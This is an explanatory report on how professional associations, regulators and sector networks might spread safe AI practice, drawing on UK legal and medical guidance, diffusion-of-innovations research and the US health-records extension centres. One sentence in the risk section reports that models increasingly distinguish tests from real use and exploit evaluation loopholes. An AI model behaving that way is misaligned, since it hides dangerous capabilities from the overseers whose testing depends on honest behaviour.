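# Professional associations, peak bodies and sector networks as channels for safe AI practice

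## What are intermediary institutions, and what could they do about AI risk?

An intermediary institution is an organisation that sits between the people who make or govern a technology and the people who use it, and has ongoing relationships with both groups or at least with the users. Examples include professional associations, trade unions, licensing authorities, umbrella groups for charities and publicly funded advice offices. Most existed long before the current wave of artificial intelligence, and few have it as their main business.

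Intermediary institutions come into the discussion of AI risk because the small number of companies that build the most capable AI systems rarely deal directly with the hundreds of millions of people who use them. Companies publish usage policies and governments publish principles, usually in terms broad enough to cover both a hospital and a corner shop. Somebody still has to work out what those terms require of a solicitor drafting a court document, or of a volunteer helping a stranger with a benefits form. Intermediary institutions already do this sort of work for other rules and tools, but it is less clear whether they can do it for AI, or whether they can tell AI companies what goes wrong.

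### The kinds of body

A professional association is a membership body for one occupation that teaches, advises and speaks for its members. One example is the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), for family doctors (GPs) in the UK. A professional regulator, such as the General Medical Council (GMC) for UK doctors, has legal power to license and discipline practitioners, which the RCGP does not have. A GP can let their RCGP membership lapse and keep seeing patients, but nobody can practise as a doctor in the UK without a GMC licence. Ten organisations regulate health professionals in the UK and social workers in England by law, according to the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees them.

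Representation and regulation are less clearly separated in the legal profession. Under the *Legal Services Act 2007*, the approved regulator of solicitors in England and Wales is the Law Society, which is also their professional association. The Act requires internal rules to keep the representative side from prejudicing the regulatory side, so a separate arm, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), makes the regulatory decisions, as the SRA's *Independent regulation* explains. The Law Society has defended this arrangement against people who would prefer complete separation, like that between the GMC and the British Medical Association, the doctors' association and trade union. In practice, the Law Society advises solicitors and the SRA disciplines them.

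Since 9 March 2026, the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) has required its members and regulated firms to adopt AI governance policies, maintain risk registers and document their due diligence. The law firm Beale & Co calls this the first binding global standard on AI from a professional body.

Charities work differently, because the members of their umbrella groups are organisations. In Australia, a group that represents the organisations in one sector is called a peak body; the Australian Council of Social Service is an example. The National Council for Voluntary Organisations (NCVO) does a similar job for charities in England. A sector network is looser. Its members share advice, training or tools but otherwise run themselves. Trussell, the British food-bank charity, supports food banks that are independent charities, and under its *Complaints policy and procedure* a complaint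 about one of them should go to that food bank first. An extension centre is a funded local office whose staff help people adopt a new practice, modelled on the offices that advise American farmers. The US government funded extension centres to help small medical practices take up electronic records.

### Six powers, unevenly held

| Power | Who holds it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Teach | Every kind of body | Members can ignore the lesson |
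| Certify | Mostly professional associations | A certificate shows that someone passed, and little about how they work afterwards |
| Set standards | Associations for their members, regulators for everyone they license | A standard binds only where a regulator, court or contract makes it binding |
| Discipline | Regulators, through the licence; an association can at most expel a member | It reaches the practitioner and leaves the AI company alone |
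| Bargain | Unions, with employers; associations and peak bodies can mostly only lobby | The other side must be willing, or under a legal duty, to negotiate |
| Collect reports | Any of them, though only a regulator can make reporting a professional duty | Reports help only if they reach someone who can fix the fault |

Of the roles these institutions could play, certification attracts the most hope. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) defines it as recognition of a professional's competence, usually after training and an examination. The study interviewed 15 professionals and experts connected with AI assurance, the work of measuring and communicating whether AI systems deserve trust. The interviewees wanted certification, but disagreed about who should offer it and warned that it might not make practice consistent enough to be effective. BCS, the British professional body for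 computing, is more confident. Its *AI assurance* describes professional bodies as essential because they set the standards, and their certificates and registers give employers confidence in the people they hire. BCS reports in *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* that the UK government has launched a consortium to do some of this for AI assurance, and that its aims include clear expectations for skills and conduct.

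Most of these bodies have no power to bargain. Unions are an exception. They negotiate over how employers bring AI into a job, and the American Federation of Teachers has made agreements directly with AI companies. Charity groups can only make requests, as the Civil Society Group, a coalition of UK charity umbrella bodies, did in 2025 when it asked the government for a jointly written plan on AI training and a fund to narrow the gap between small and large charities, according to Mondaq's *The Civil Society Group urges the government to support charities* (2025). Buyers can also combine. The Law Society's *Generative AI*, a guide aimed mainly at small and medium-sized firms, suggests that they might form a consortium to procure, use and review AI tools.

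### Advice going down, experience going up

Most information passes from institution to member, as with the Law Society's guide and the guidelines issued by bar associations such as New York's. *Mapping and understanding the AI governance ecosystem* (Casovan and Sentinella, 2025) charts who does what in the field, and shows professional associations supplying knowledge, education and community. The chart refers to associations of AI governance specialists, but the description applies more widely. It does not show associations passing users' complaints back to developers.

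Intermediary institutions do sometimes report AI faults upward, to the people responsible for the tools. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British group that explains tax to people who cannot pay for advice, put tax questions to the government's GOV.UK chatbot and published the mistakes. One answer, about the charge that claws back winter fuel payments from people on higher incomes, opened with a line that a hurried reader could take as final, and only later suggested checking total income against the threshold. The government's tests had put the chatbot's accuracy at 90% across all topics. LITRG found it was less accurate on tax, but noted that its own sample was much smaller. The chatbot's owner could use a report like this because it includes the question, the answer and the fault.

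A full feedback channel carries users' experience to an AI company in a form it can act on. Other reports do part of this. The RCGP and the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, used the College's annual survey and a series of focus groups to learn how GPs use AI. They found that 28% used it, most often for notes and other documentation (RCGP, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2026). The College also gave evidence to a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare (RCGP, *Organisational response to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency*, 2026). The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026 (Law Gazette, 2026), but these concern what lawyers did, so they are a poor substitute for a feedback channel. A file on a solicitor who cited a non-existent case has to establish which rule the solicitor broke, but need not record which model produced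 the case or what it was asked. The Law Society does advise firms to document a tool's inputs, outputs and errors, which a feedback channel would need.

### Risks that users can act on, and risks they cannot

A use-level risk is harm that depends on how a person or organisation uses an AI system. The standard example is a solicitor who files an invented citation that a few minutes of checking would have caught. A model-level risk is harm that arises from what the system can or tends to do, which users alone cannot fix. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real-world use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could then go undetected before a company releases the model.

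Solicitors can deal with a false citation because the law reports exist, reading them is part of the job, and nothing goes to court without a lawyer's approval. They have no such safeguards against a model that behaves differently when it is being tested. A solicitor sees only a few conversations, cannot inspect the model or rerun the developer's evaluations, and may never meet the people a failure would hurt. Even if every solicitor in England were perfectly diligent, the risk would be about the same. An association can do somewhat more than its members by declining to recommend a product, pressing governments for outside testing, or pooling reports until a pattern shows, but these measures all rely on putting pressure on others to act.

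Health regulators have begun to make the same distinction. Under the GMC's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, doctors answer for the decisions they take with AI, while those who create, test and update the technology remain responsible for that work once the technology is in use. The GMC does not approve devices, which is the job of the medicines regulator, the MHRA. Participants at a workshop on AI guidance, summarised in the Professional Standards Authority's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warned against making frontline staff solely responsible for system-level risks. They used the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when a system they barely control fails.

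How often a model confidently invents things depends largely on its developer, while users determine whether an invention reaches a court or a patient's record. Users may become less able to catch these errors. In *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, Lovett (2026) argues that people can only check AI well if they have the deep knowledge that junior work used to build, and that firms now have reason to hand that work to AI. Lovett cites an experiment in which people did better at a skill-building task with AI help but lost the advantage once they worked without it. Lovett acknowledges that the decline of a whole profession's expertise is a prediction from such findings. Professional associations are among the places where a response might develop.

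### One risk in three jobs

Take the general principle that people should check what an AI system tells them, because it can state false things fluently.

Under the SRA's warning notice *Misuse of AI* (17 August 2026), solicitors should be sure that every case they cite to a court is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation and advances the argument. In practice, that means opening each case in a reliable source and reading it to check that it supports the point, as well as confirming that it exists. The Law Society describes an April 2026 judgment in which the judge referred two solicitors to the SRA, partly because cases they cited did not support the point or concerned another subject. Solicitors are also responsible for the drafts of trainees they supervise, and blaming the software is no defence. Anyone who ignores the notice risks disciplinary action.

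A GP is more likely to meet the problem in an ambient scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the notes. Under NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, last edited in May 2026, the GP must check the notes every time, soon enough for the review to be meaningful, and correct any errors before the notes enter the patient's record. If the scribe has also translated, someone who knows the language may need to check the translation. An older duty in the GMC's *Extracts from Good medical practice* also requires doctors to take reasonable steps to check that information is accurate. If the software puts a patient at risk, the GP must report it, because the GMC counts digital tools among the medical devices whose adverse incidents doctors have to report. The Australian GPs' college has advised members to treat chatbots as a supplement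 and never as the only source for a clinical decision, according to Healthed's *Should GPs be using ChatGPT in clinic?*.

The food-bank manager has no licence to lose and much less guidance. A volunteer might ask a chatbot which benefits a visitor can claim. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, and its collaborators tested AI models on more than 22,000 synthetic questions about public services, based on 2,781 pages of the government's website. The models were generally accurate, with a long tail of bad answers. One wrongly told a person caring for an orphaned child that Guardian's Allowance was only for guardians of a child who had died. That model was small and freely downloadable, and newer systems probably make fewer such mistakes. But a volunteer cannot tell a bad answer from a good one by its tone.

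So the manager would tell volunteers not to pass on a chatbot's answers about entitlement, to check the official page for the benefit against the visitor's circumstances, and to send complicated cases to a trained adviser. But Trussell (2026) concedes that advice provision at food banks lacks the capacity to address financial hardship at scale. The manager would also have to work most of this out alone. The Charity Commission's *Charities and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) tells trustees to use AI responsibly and in a way that furthers the charity's purposes. The Fundraising Regulator wants a human to check AI content for accuracy, but only in fundraising. NCVO's *How AI can help small charities*, last reviewed in August 2026, lists misinformation among the risks and recommends chatbots for summarising dense regulatory guidance, without telling the reader to check the summary. Across the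 three jobs, the instructions are vaguer where the institutions issuing them have less power.

### The case for these bodies, and the doubts

The people who run such bodies usually make the case for them by citing trust, knowledge of the work and existing channels. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals that also sells certificates in AI governance, argues that a profession with its own credentials, codes and vocabulary puts responsible governance into practice "more nimbly" than regulation and enforcement alone. It cites the privacy profession, where organisations struggled to find qualified people once data protection law required them. But this example also supports the case for regulation, since by the IAPP's own account demand surged when regulators stepped in.

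The stronger argument is that intermediary institutions have knowledge that developers and legislators need. The RCGP wants developers to work alongside healthcare providers and professional bodies as standard practice, and it is hard to see who else could tell a software company what a ten-minute appointment is like. *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues, 2025) collected questionnaires from 12 decision makers, including a senator who said they could not grasp the nuances of so many issues without interest organisations. The senator also checks these organisations' claims independently and asks them who disagrees. Intermediaries can also use existing channels to reach their sectors. The SRA, for example, can point solicitors to an ethics helpline, events and a newsletter that predate the warning notice.

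The most obvious objection to relying on these institutions is that they are slow. According to the Law Society, a person in a tax tribunal was found to have relied on AI-invented cases in December 2023. The SRA issued its warning notice 32 months later. The Professional Standards Authority has responded to the question of whether professional regulation is late to AI by saying that regulators must balance timing against the risk of obstructing useful innovation, and that many of the relevant expectations already apply. This response has some merit, since the rule against misleading a court already covered people who used AI.

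The objection about self-interest is harder to answer. Associations depend on subscriptions and speak for their members, whose interests can conflict with those of clients or patients when something goes wrong. Legal Futures' *Law Society censure “shows that LSB governance rules work”* reports that the Legal Services Board, which oversees legal regulators, publicly censured the Law Society for arrangements that could have interfered with the Solicitors Regulation Authority. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, took the censure as proof that the safeguards work, though it could equally show that they are needed.

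These institutions also do not reach everyone. According to the Professional Standards Authority's workshop, some health and care workers belong to no statutory or accredited register, so protection has to come from employers or future law. NCVO cites a 2023 survey in which 44% of small charities used or planned to use AI, compared with 64% of large ones, and the small charities had less time, money and skill to spare for it. The person in the December 2023 tribunal had no lawyer, so advice from a lawyers' association would not have reached them.

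## How do new practices spread among professionals?

A professional association that wants its members to check what AI tells them is trying to change the habits of thousands of people it rarely sees at work. Sociologists have studied this kind of problem for decades under the name "diffusion of innovations", and some of their best-known evidence concerns doctors.

The standard account comes from the American sociologist Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) drew heavily on research into how farmers took up new methods. He defined diffusion as the process by which people in a social system tell each other about an innovation, through particular channels and over time. The innovation can be a seed, a drug, software or a routine, as long as it is new to the person deciding whether to take it up.

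### What makes a practice easy to adopt

Rogers argued that five perceived qualities affect how fast an innovation spreads. People adopt an innovation sooner when they think it is better than what they do now (relative advantage), when it fits their values and ways of working (compatibility), when it is simple, when they can try it on a small scale, and when they can see the results. Ambient scribes, which draft GPs' notes, do well on most of these. A GP can try one for an afternoon, notice at once that they are typing less, and tell a colleague about it the same day.

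The decision to adopt an innovation has stages. A person learns that the innovation exists, forms an opinion of it, decides for or against it, puts it to use, and then looks for confirmation that the choice was right. Some people stop using the innovation at that last stage. Rogers held that advertising has the most influence early, when people are finding out about an innovation, and that colleagues have more influence when people are making up their minds.

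The share of people who have adopted a new practice usually follows an S-shaped curve over time, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off as few non-adopters remain. Rogers called the first 2.5% to adopt innovators, the next 13.5% early adopters, and so on down to the last 16%, the laggards. These percentages come from cut-off points on a bell curve, so they hold by definition and are not evidence about any particular profession.

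Opinion leaders, the practitioners whose peers look to them for advice on new practices, are seldom the first to adopt one. A surgeon who tries every new technique becomes known for it, so colleagues learn little from seeing that surgeon adopt another. Opinion leaders tend to adopt a little later, and their colleagues take this as a sign that the practice is sound. If Rogers was right, an association with 50,000 members could concentrate on a few hundred opinion leaders and let the other members follow. That works only if people adopt a practice because their peers have, and the most famous evidence for this turned out to be weaker than it looked.

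### Doctors and a new antibiotic

*Medical Innovation* (1966), by the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel, traced the spread of the antibiotic tetracycline among doctors in four small Illinois cities after it went on sale in November 1953. To map who talked to whom, interviewers asked 228 doctors to name up to three colleagues with whom they discussed medical practice and up to three to whom they turned for advice. The researchers used prescription records, rather than the doctors' recollections, to determine when each of 125 general practitioners first prescribed the drug. About 87% of them did so within 17 months.

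In Coleman, Katz and Menzel's Illinois study, doctors who discussed cases or shared advice tended to start prescribing a new drug at about the same time. The researchers attributed this to uncertainty, because a doctor cannot easily judge a new drug alone. In ambiguous situations, they wrote, "people turn to each other for cues". Burt (1987), in *Social Contagion and Innovation*, quotes this passage and tests it against a rival explanation, in which doctors watch their competitors. Two doctors who treat the same sort of patients and have the same professional contacts could replace each other, so each has a reason not to fall behind, even if they never speak. Burt reanalysed the Illinois data and found signs of influence between doctors in equivalent positions, but none between doctors who only talked to each other. Even the competitive effect was not the main driver, since a doctor's own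 preferences mattered a great deal.

Neither explanation took much account of the drug companies. Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, examined what Illinois doctors would have seen and heard in 1954. Lederle, the first company to sell tetracycline, budgeted for 105 mailings to every physician in the United States in the first year, about two a week. It also advertised in national, state and county medical journals and sent salesmen, known as detail men, to visit doctors. Tetracycline was also easy to judge. It belonged to a familiar family of drugs, had fewer side effects than its rivals and cost patients the same, and doctors could soon tell whether it was working. When the original interviewers asked what had first influenced them, 57% of doctors credited detail men and 7% credited colleagues.

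To test the idea, Van den Bulte and Lilien estimated the chance that a doctor who had not yet prescribed tetracycline would do so in a given month. They accounted for the doctor's age, the number of journals received, a few other characteristics and the share of the doctor's contacts who had already adopted the drug. Before they accounted for advertising, the odds of adoption were two to three times higher for a doctor whose contacts had all adopted than for one whose contacts had not adopted at all. They then added the number of advertising pages in three widely read medical magazines, assuming that the effect of advertising fades by a quarter each month. In all four versions of the analysis, the effect of peers was no longer statistically significant, while the effect of Lederle's advertising was. Van den Bulte and Lilien compare this to Max Weber's example of people who open their umbrellas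 at the same moment because it is raining, not because they are responding to each other. Advertising and adoption had risen together, and earlier researchers had attributed the whole rise in adoption to the influence of colleagues.

The reanalysis also has limits. Its advertising figures vary by month but not by doctor, and there were no records of how often drug salesmen visited each practice. Van den Bulte and Lilien also concede that their model does not separate hearing about a drug from judging it, so it could miss a moderate peer effect on judgement. There is a hint of such an effect in the original interviews, where only 10% of doctors named colleagues as their first source of information about tetracycline, but 28% named them as their last source before adopting, more than named any other. After the reanalysis, the Illinois data no longer show that peers drove adoption, but they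 don't rule out peer influence.

### When peers matter

A riskier drug gave a different result. Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente (2011), in *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, studied a new treatment for a chronic, potentially fatal viral infection. Doctors could not quickly tell whether it worked, and a medical journal had published an editorial urging restraint until there was more long-term evidence. Of the 185 doctors they analysed in San Francisco, Los Angeles and New York, 65 (35%) prescribed it within 17 months.

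This time the researchers knew how many sales calls each doctor received each month, and peer influence remained after they controlled for those calls. Doctors responded to how much their contacts prescribed, but whether a contact had adopted the drug made no detectable difference. The effect appeared only among doctors who did not think of themselves as especially influential, roughly the lower 43% on a self-rating scale. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were 65 adopters and only one of the three measures of influence gave a significant result. But it fits the idea that people consult their peers when a choice is risky and the results are slow to appear. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, a study of doctors in Manhattan, also found that both marketing and nearby colleagues affected adoption. It estimated the social multiplier, the extra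 effect that marketing gains because doctors influence one another, at only about 11%.

Iyengar and colleagues also compared two ways of finding opinion leaders: asking doctors how influential they were, and counting how many colleagues named them as someone they consulted or sent patients to. The two measures were only weakly correlated (0.32). Doctors named by more colleagues adopted earlier, even after allowing for sales calls and how heavily they prescribed older drugs. An association that recruits "AI champions" by asking for volunteers will therefore get people who think they are influential. To find the people who influence their colleagues, it would have to ask members whom they go to for advice.

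### Putting the two influences in one equation

In 1969 Frank Bass, an American marketing scholar, published a model that combines outside influence and peer influence:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of people who have adopted so far, and 1 − F is the share who have not. The term in the first bracket is the rate at which the remaining people adopt. Part of it, p, is constant and stands for outside influence such as advertising, guidance or a regulator's letter. The other part, qF, stands for peer influence and grows as more people adopt. If nobody has adopted at the start, the solution is

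F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

and, when q is larger than p, adoption is fastest at time ln(q/p)/(p + q), when a little under half of the people have adopted. With no peer influence at all, the curve has no slow start. It is steepest on the first day and flattens from then on.

Suppose an AI tool and a habit of checking its output spread through the same profession. Peer influence is equally strong for both (q = 0.4 a year), but the tool has a sales force behind it, so its p is 0.03, compared with 0.01 for the habit. These numbers are invented.

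| | AI tool | Checking habit |
|---|---|---|
| Outside influence, p | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Share of members by year 5 | 34.6% | 14.2% |
| Share of members by year 8 | 67.8% | 38.4% |
| Share of members by year 10 | 83.5% | 59.1% |
| Time of fastest spread | 6.0 years | 9.0 years |

By year 5, at least 20% of members use the tool without the habit, even if everyone who has the habit also uses the tool. The gap grows to about 29 percentage points around year 8 and is still 24 points at year 10. It comes entirely from the difference in outside influence at the start, which peer influence then magnifies. An association could close the gap by tripling the outside influence on the habit to match the tool's. If it relied on peers instead, it would have to raise peer influence (q) from 0.4 to about 0.73 just to bring the habit level with the tool at year 5.

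The equation is better for thinking through a case like this than for finding out what caused a real curve. Van den Bulte and Lilien point out that an S-curve can appear without peer influence. If a product's price falls steadily and the amounts people are willing to pay follow a bell curve, sales will also follow an S-curve. Someone fitting the Bass model to those sales would find a sizeable q and could wrongly conclude that customers were copying each other.

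### Why organisations grow alike

Rogers and Bass dealt mainly with individual choices, but a solicitor or a nurse often uses whatever the employer has bought, under the employer's policy. In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (2000) asked why organisations in the same field come to resemble each other. They argued that the main force for bureaucracy had shifted from market competition to the state and the professions, which exert three kinds of pressure.

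Coercive pressure comes from bodies that an organisation depends on, such as a government, a regulator or a large customer. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors applied this pressure when it made AI governance policies compulsory.

Organisations imitate each other when they are unsure what to do. A mid-sized law firm that does not know what an AI policy should contain might copy a larger rival's published policy and change the name at the top, even though the rival may have been guessing too.

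Professional norms come from shared training and from people moving between employers. Someone who earns an IAPP certificate in AI governance and then changes jobs is likely to propose the same committees, assessments and vocabulary at the new employer, because the training presented them as good practice.

In practice these pressures overlap. *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) recounts what DiMaggio and Powell saw at WNET, a New York public television station that lost much of its government funding under the Reagan administration. The station had to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington, and it also hired consultants, who recommended the kind of top-down structure that other broadcasters already had.

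Organisations that become more alike do not necessarily improve. The newsletter essay *The Responsible AI Cage*, in its account of the theory, gives the example of hospitals and universities, which grew more alike without obviously getting better. Meyer and Rowan had already argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt formal structures partly because doing so makes them look legitimate, and often keep those structures well apart from daily work. A firm can keep its AI risk register up to date while a trainee files chatbot output unchecked, and a regulator that measured progress by counting registers would miss this.

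### Spreading a tool and spreading its safe use

Researchers in this tradition mostly record adoption as a single event, such as the date of a first prescription, and rarely ask whether people use what they adopted well. Van den Bulte and Lilien cite a study that did, from about the time tetracycline came on the market. Osler Peterson and colleagues watched 88 general practitioners in North Carolina at work for three days or a little more each. Two-thirds of them gave antibiotics to every patient with a respiratory infection without trying to find out whether the cause was viral or bacterial, although antibiotics do nothing against viruses. The drugs had spread much further among these doctors than the judgement about when to use them.

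There is good reason to expect a similar gap with AI. Checking a citation does badly on most of Rogers's five qualities. It takes up time that the tool was supposed to save, and its benefit is a mistake that doesn't happen. Rogers called such measures preventive innovations and noted that they tend to spread slowly. Colleagues can see that someone uses a chatbot and may hear how much work it gets through, but they seldom see the half hour spent in the law reports afterwards. If heavy users are the most persuasive, as Iyengar and colleagues found for the drug they studied, they may pass on heavy use without the habit of checking.

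The Bass model also assumes that no one who adopts a practice gives it up. People have a reason to keep using a tool that saves them time, but a habit of checking its output is most likely to lapse when the tool is usually right. If a fifth of the members who check their output stop each year, 0.2F must be subtracted from the right-hand side of the equation. With the same invented values as before, the habit then levels off at about 52% of members, even though those who lapse can take it up again.

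Faster adoption is not always better. The doctors who held off on the antiviral drug were doing what the editorial had advised. A researcher who measures only uptake will count a charity that decides not to let volunteers use a chatbot for benefits questions as a non-adopter, just like one that has never heard of chatbots.

The tool's seller also profits from each new user and can afford to keep reminding people about it, while usually only an association or a regulator promotes the habit of checking. In Van den Bulte and Lilien's best-fitting estimate, drug advertising lost a quarter of its effect each month, so only a tenth was left after eight months, though slower rates of decay fitted the data nearly as well. If professional guidance fades at a similar rate, a single warning notice will do little against a product that is advertised every week.

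## What did the spread of electronic health records show about local help?

Between 2010 and 2016, the US government funded about 60 local organisations to help small medical practices move from paper charts to electronic health records. Their staff visited practices, called every couple of weeks and kept helping until the doctors could use the new system and claim the subsidy for it. The government also paid outside evaluators to find out whether this worked. Their results help show what an intermediary institution can achieve when it does more than send out advice, though they leave many questions unanswered.

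### A subsidy and 60 local offices

The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act of 2009 (HITECH) provided the money. In 2007, fewer than 4% of office-based doctors had a fully functional electronic system, one that could send a prescription to the pharmacy or order a lab test, according to American Institutes for Research's *Evaluation of the Regional Extension Center Program* (2016). Cost, a shortage of technical staff and the working time lost during the switch held doctors back, and small practices lagged behind large ones.

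HITECH offered doctors both money and help. The money came through Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance schemes for older and for poorer Americans. Clinicians who made "meaningful use" of a certified system could receive up to $44,000 over five years from Medicare or up to $63,750 over six years from Medicaid. To pass Stage 1 in 2012, they had to meet 15 core objectives, such as prescribing electronically and keeping an up-to-date list of diagnoses, and five of ten optional objectives. Doctors who had not qualified through Medicare by 2015 faced cuts to their payments.

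Regional Extension Centers provided the local help. The federal office for health IT made 62 awards to 60 organisations, aiming to help at least 100,000 clinicians. It gave priority to primary care practices with fewer than ten clinicians, rural clinics, and practices where many patients were poor or uninsured.

The health centres were modelled on American farm extension, which *REC Program Evaluation Interim Report* (Farrar, Wang and colleagues, 2014) traces to the Smith-Lever Act of 1914. Under that Act, the federal government gives each state money for local offices that bring university research to farmers through teaching and demonstrations. About 2,900 of these offices were still open a century later. Farm productivity rose dramatically over that time because of machinery, fertiliser and hybrid seeds. Extension staff introduced many farmers to these, but it is hard to say how much later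 the farmers would have found them on their own. Evaluators of the health centres faced the same difficulty.

The programme cost more than $700 million. Each centre received between $500,000 and $750,000 a year for the first two years. The rest depended on results, with up to $5,000 for each clinician, paid in instalments when the clinician enrolled, adopted a system and reached Stage 1. This gave the centres a reason to help clinicians all the way to Stage 1, but it was hard on the 14 newly founded organisations. They had to recruit clients before they had earned much, and some took out bank loans.

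### What the centres did

The evaluators interviewed 259 people connected with 17 of the centres, including staff, clients, local partners and software vendors. They found three ways of running a centre. Eight centres acted mainly as consultants and ran like small businesses, often under managers who had worked in sales or start-ups. Four were conveners, which mainly brought together medical societies, state agencies and other local bodies to provide the help. Three were "constituency" centres, existing organisations that used the grant to do more for members or clients they already had. The other two mixed these approaches. A professional association that took on this work would most resemble a constituency centre. One interviewee described the help as a member service, offered free because the organisation mainly wanted to keep its members satisfied.

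All the interviewees who discussed trust agreed that the best way to reach doctors was through people or organisations the doctors already knew. Some doctors resented the government telling them how to practise, so a centre had an easier start if the medical society or a prominent local doctor backed it. In rural areas, centres hired people who lived nearby and had worked in local clinics. One interviewee told Farrar and colleagues that doctors found it hard to trust vendors' staff from other states, who might be gone the next day.

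Most advisers contacted each practice at least every two weeks, and one called the method "general pressure relentlessly applied". Some took practices through each step in person and sat with doctors who cried or swore in frustration. Others handed out toolkits and set tasks to finish before the next visit. A centre in Nebraska sent a clinical adviser and an IT technician together so that they could answer both clinical and technical questions promptly. Many centres also put practices that used the same software in touch with each other, because advisers could not master every product and the doctors often knew their own system better.

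These are the judgements of people who ran, used or worked with the centres. The evaluators had no figures for how much time advisers spent with each practice, so they could not check whether more visits led to better results.

### Doctors who joined and doctors who did not

By December 2014, more than 130,000 participating clinicians had adopted electronic records and more than 100,000 had reached meaningful use. The programme had met its target, but many of those clinicians would have bought a system anyway. To estimate how many, the evaluators compared primary care doctors who had enrolled with a centre to similar doctors who had not.

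The researchers estimated each doctor's chance of enrolling from recorded characteristics of the doctor and the county, then paired each participant with a nonparticipant who had a similar chance. They sampled 4,638 doctors from these pairs, and half answered a questionnaire in 2014. A longer telephone survey reached 1,079 doctors who had electronic records and worked in small practices or with many poor or uninsured patients. The figures below adjust for remaining differences between the groups, such as the share of patients on Medicare.

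| Outcome | Participants | Nonparticipants |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted records in 2010 or later, or after enrolling | 89% | 58% |
| Received a Stage 1 incentive by May 2014 | 68% | 12% |
| *Among doctors who had electronic records:* | | |
| Found it difficult to redesign their workflow | 54% | 51% |
| Found it difficult to protect data | 16% | 9% |
| Had help from the software vendor | 85% | 89% |
| Had help from an extension centre | 46% | 25% |
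| Had help from a professional association | 7% | 5% |
| Agreed that records help the practice deliver better care | 74% | 80% |

Participants and nonparticipants differed much more in incentive payments than in adoption. About 69% of nonparticipants were using electronic records in 2014, but only 12% had received a payment. Almost every centre helped clients claim the payment, from registering to producing the required reports. The centres may have done more to help doctors meet the government's requirements than to help them adopt the software.

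In the telephone survey, too, participants were significantly more likely than nonparticipants to use six of 14 features of their systems routinely, and five of those six were compulsory for Stage 1. For example, 83% of participants reported quality measures to government agencies, against 73% of nonparticipants. The difference in sending secure messages to patients, which Stage 1 did not require, was too small to rule out chance. The centres' clients did more of what the programme rewarded, but there is little sign that they became better users in other ways.

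Participants found the change about as hard as nonparticipants did, and had somewhat more difficulty protecting data and working out what software they needed. Because the evaluators had no data from before the programme, they could not tell whether the centres had failed to make the change easier or had made it easier for doctors who started with more trouble.

Nonparticipants were also more likely to think that electronic records improved care. The evaluators suggest that doctors who chose a system themselves valued it more than those who felt compelled to get one, and that the centres brought in sceptics. This is plausible, and if it is right, a centre can get professionals to adopt a practice without convincing them of its value. They may then drop the practice once the pressure stops.

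Few doctors in either group had help from a professional association. Several centres did rely on medical societies for introductions, but associations mostly vouched for the help, while other people usually gave it.

### How much was the centres' doing?

The comparison needs care mainly because doctors chose whether to enrol with the centres. Samuel, King and colleagues (2013) explain in *Engaging Providers in Underserved Areas to Adopt Electronic Health Records* that clinicians enrolled by signing an agreement to work towards meaningful use. The evaluators were therefore comparing doctors who had promised to try with doctors who had not. Matching on age, specialty or the number of local hospitals cannot remove that difference. Some nonparticipants will have had no interest in electronic records, which makes the centres look more effective than they were. Others may have needed no help,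 which makes the centres look less effective.

The evaluators tried to address this with an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a doctor adopts records only by affecting whether the doctor joins a centre. They used the number of teaching doctors in the county in 2005 and the number of hospitals with medical school links in 2010. This method put the odds of adoption about 10 times higher for participants, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 23, compared with 6.5 times in the main analysis. For incentive payments, the estimate fell from 18 times to 12. Both results still favour the centres. But counties with a medical school probably differ from others in ways that also affect the use of computers, so the method's assumption is doubtful.

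An earlier estimate was smaller. Lynch, Kendall and colleagues, in *The Health IT Regional Extension Center Program*, cite a 2012 finding by the US Government Accountability Office that clinicians who worked with a centre were 2.3 times more likely to have received an incentive payment. In the later evaluation, participants were more than five times as likely (68% against 12%). The gap may have widened as the centres turned from recruiting clients to getting them through Stage 1, but differences in method could also account for some of the increase. Lynch and colleagues worked for the federal office that ran the programme, and they acknowledge that their study could not separate the centres' effect from that of the incentives.

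The effects of the centres' help and the incentive payments were hard to separate because the two arrived together. Adoption was also rising generally, from 22% of primary care offices in 2009 to 40% in 2012, according to *Facilitating Ambulatory Electronic Health Record System Implementation*. The comparison group accounts for that rise, and both groups could claim the payments, but the comparison cannot show what the centres would have achieved without the payments.

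About two years after the centres won their grants, the Medicaid incentive was still not running in three of the nine states that the evaluators visited in their first round. Practices there told one centre that they would love to adopt electronic records but had no motive to do so without the incentive. Interviewees also thought that doctors would see less value in the centres if there were no incentives. This evidence suggests that the centres helped practices collect payments that the centres themselves did not fund.

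The comparison understates the centres' effect if nonparticipants also benefited from their help. A quarter of nonparticipants said that a centre or its affiliate had helped them, perhaps at a workshop or through website materials. Fewer than half of participants remembered any such help. Many centres had names that did not include "Regional Extension Center", and others worked through subcontractors, so some clients probably did not know who had sent their adviser.

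### Rural practices and Georgia

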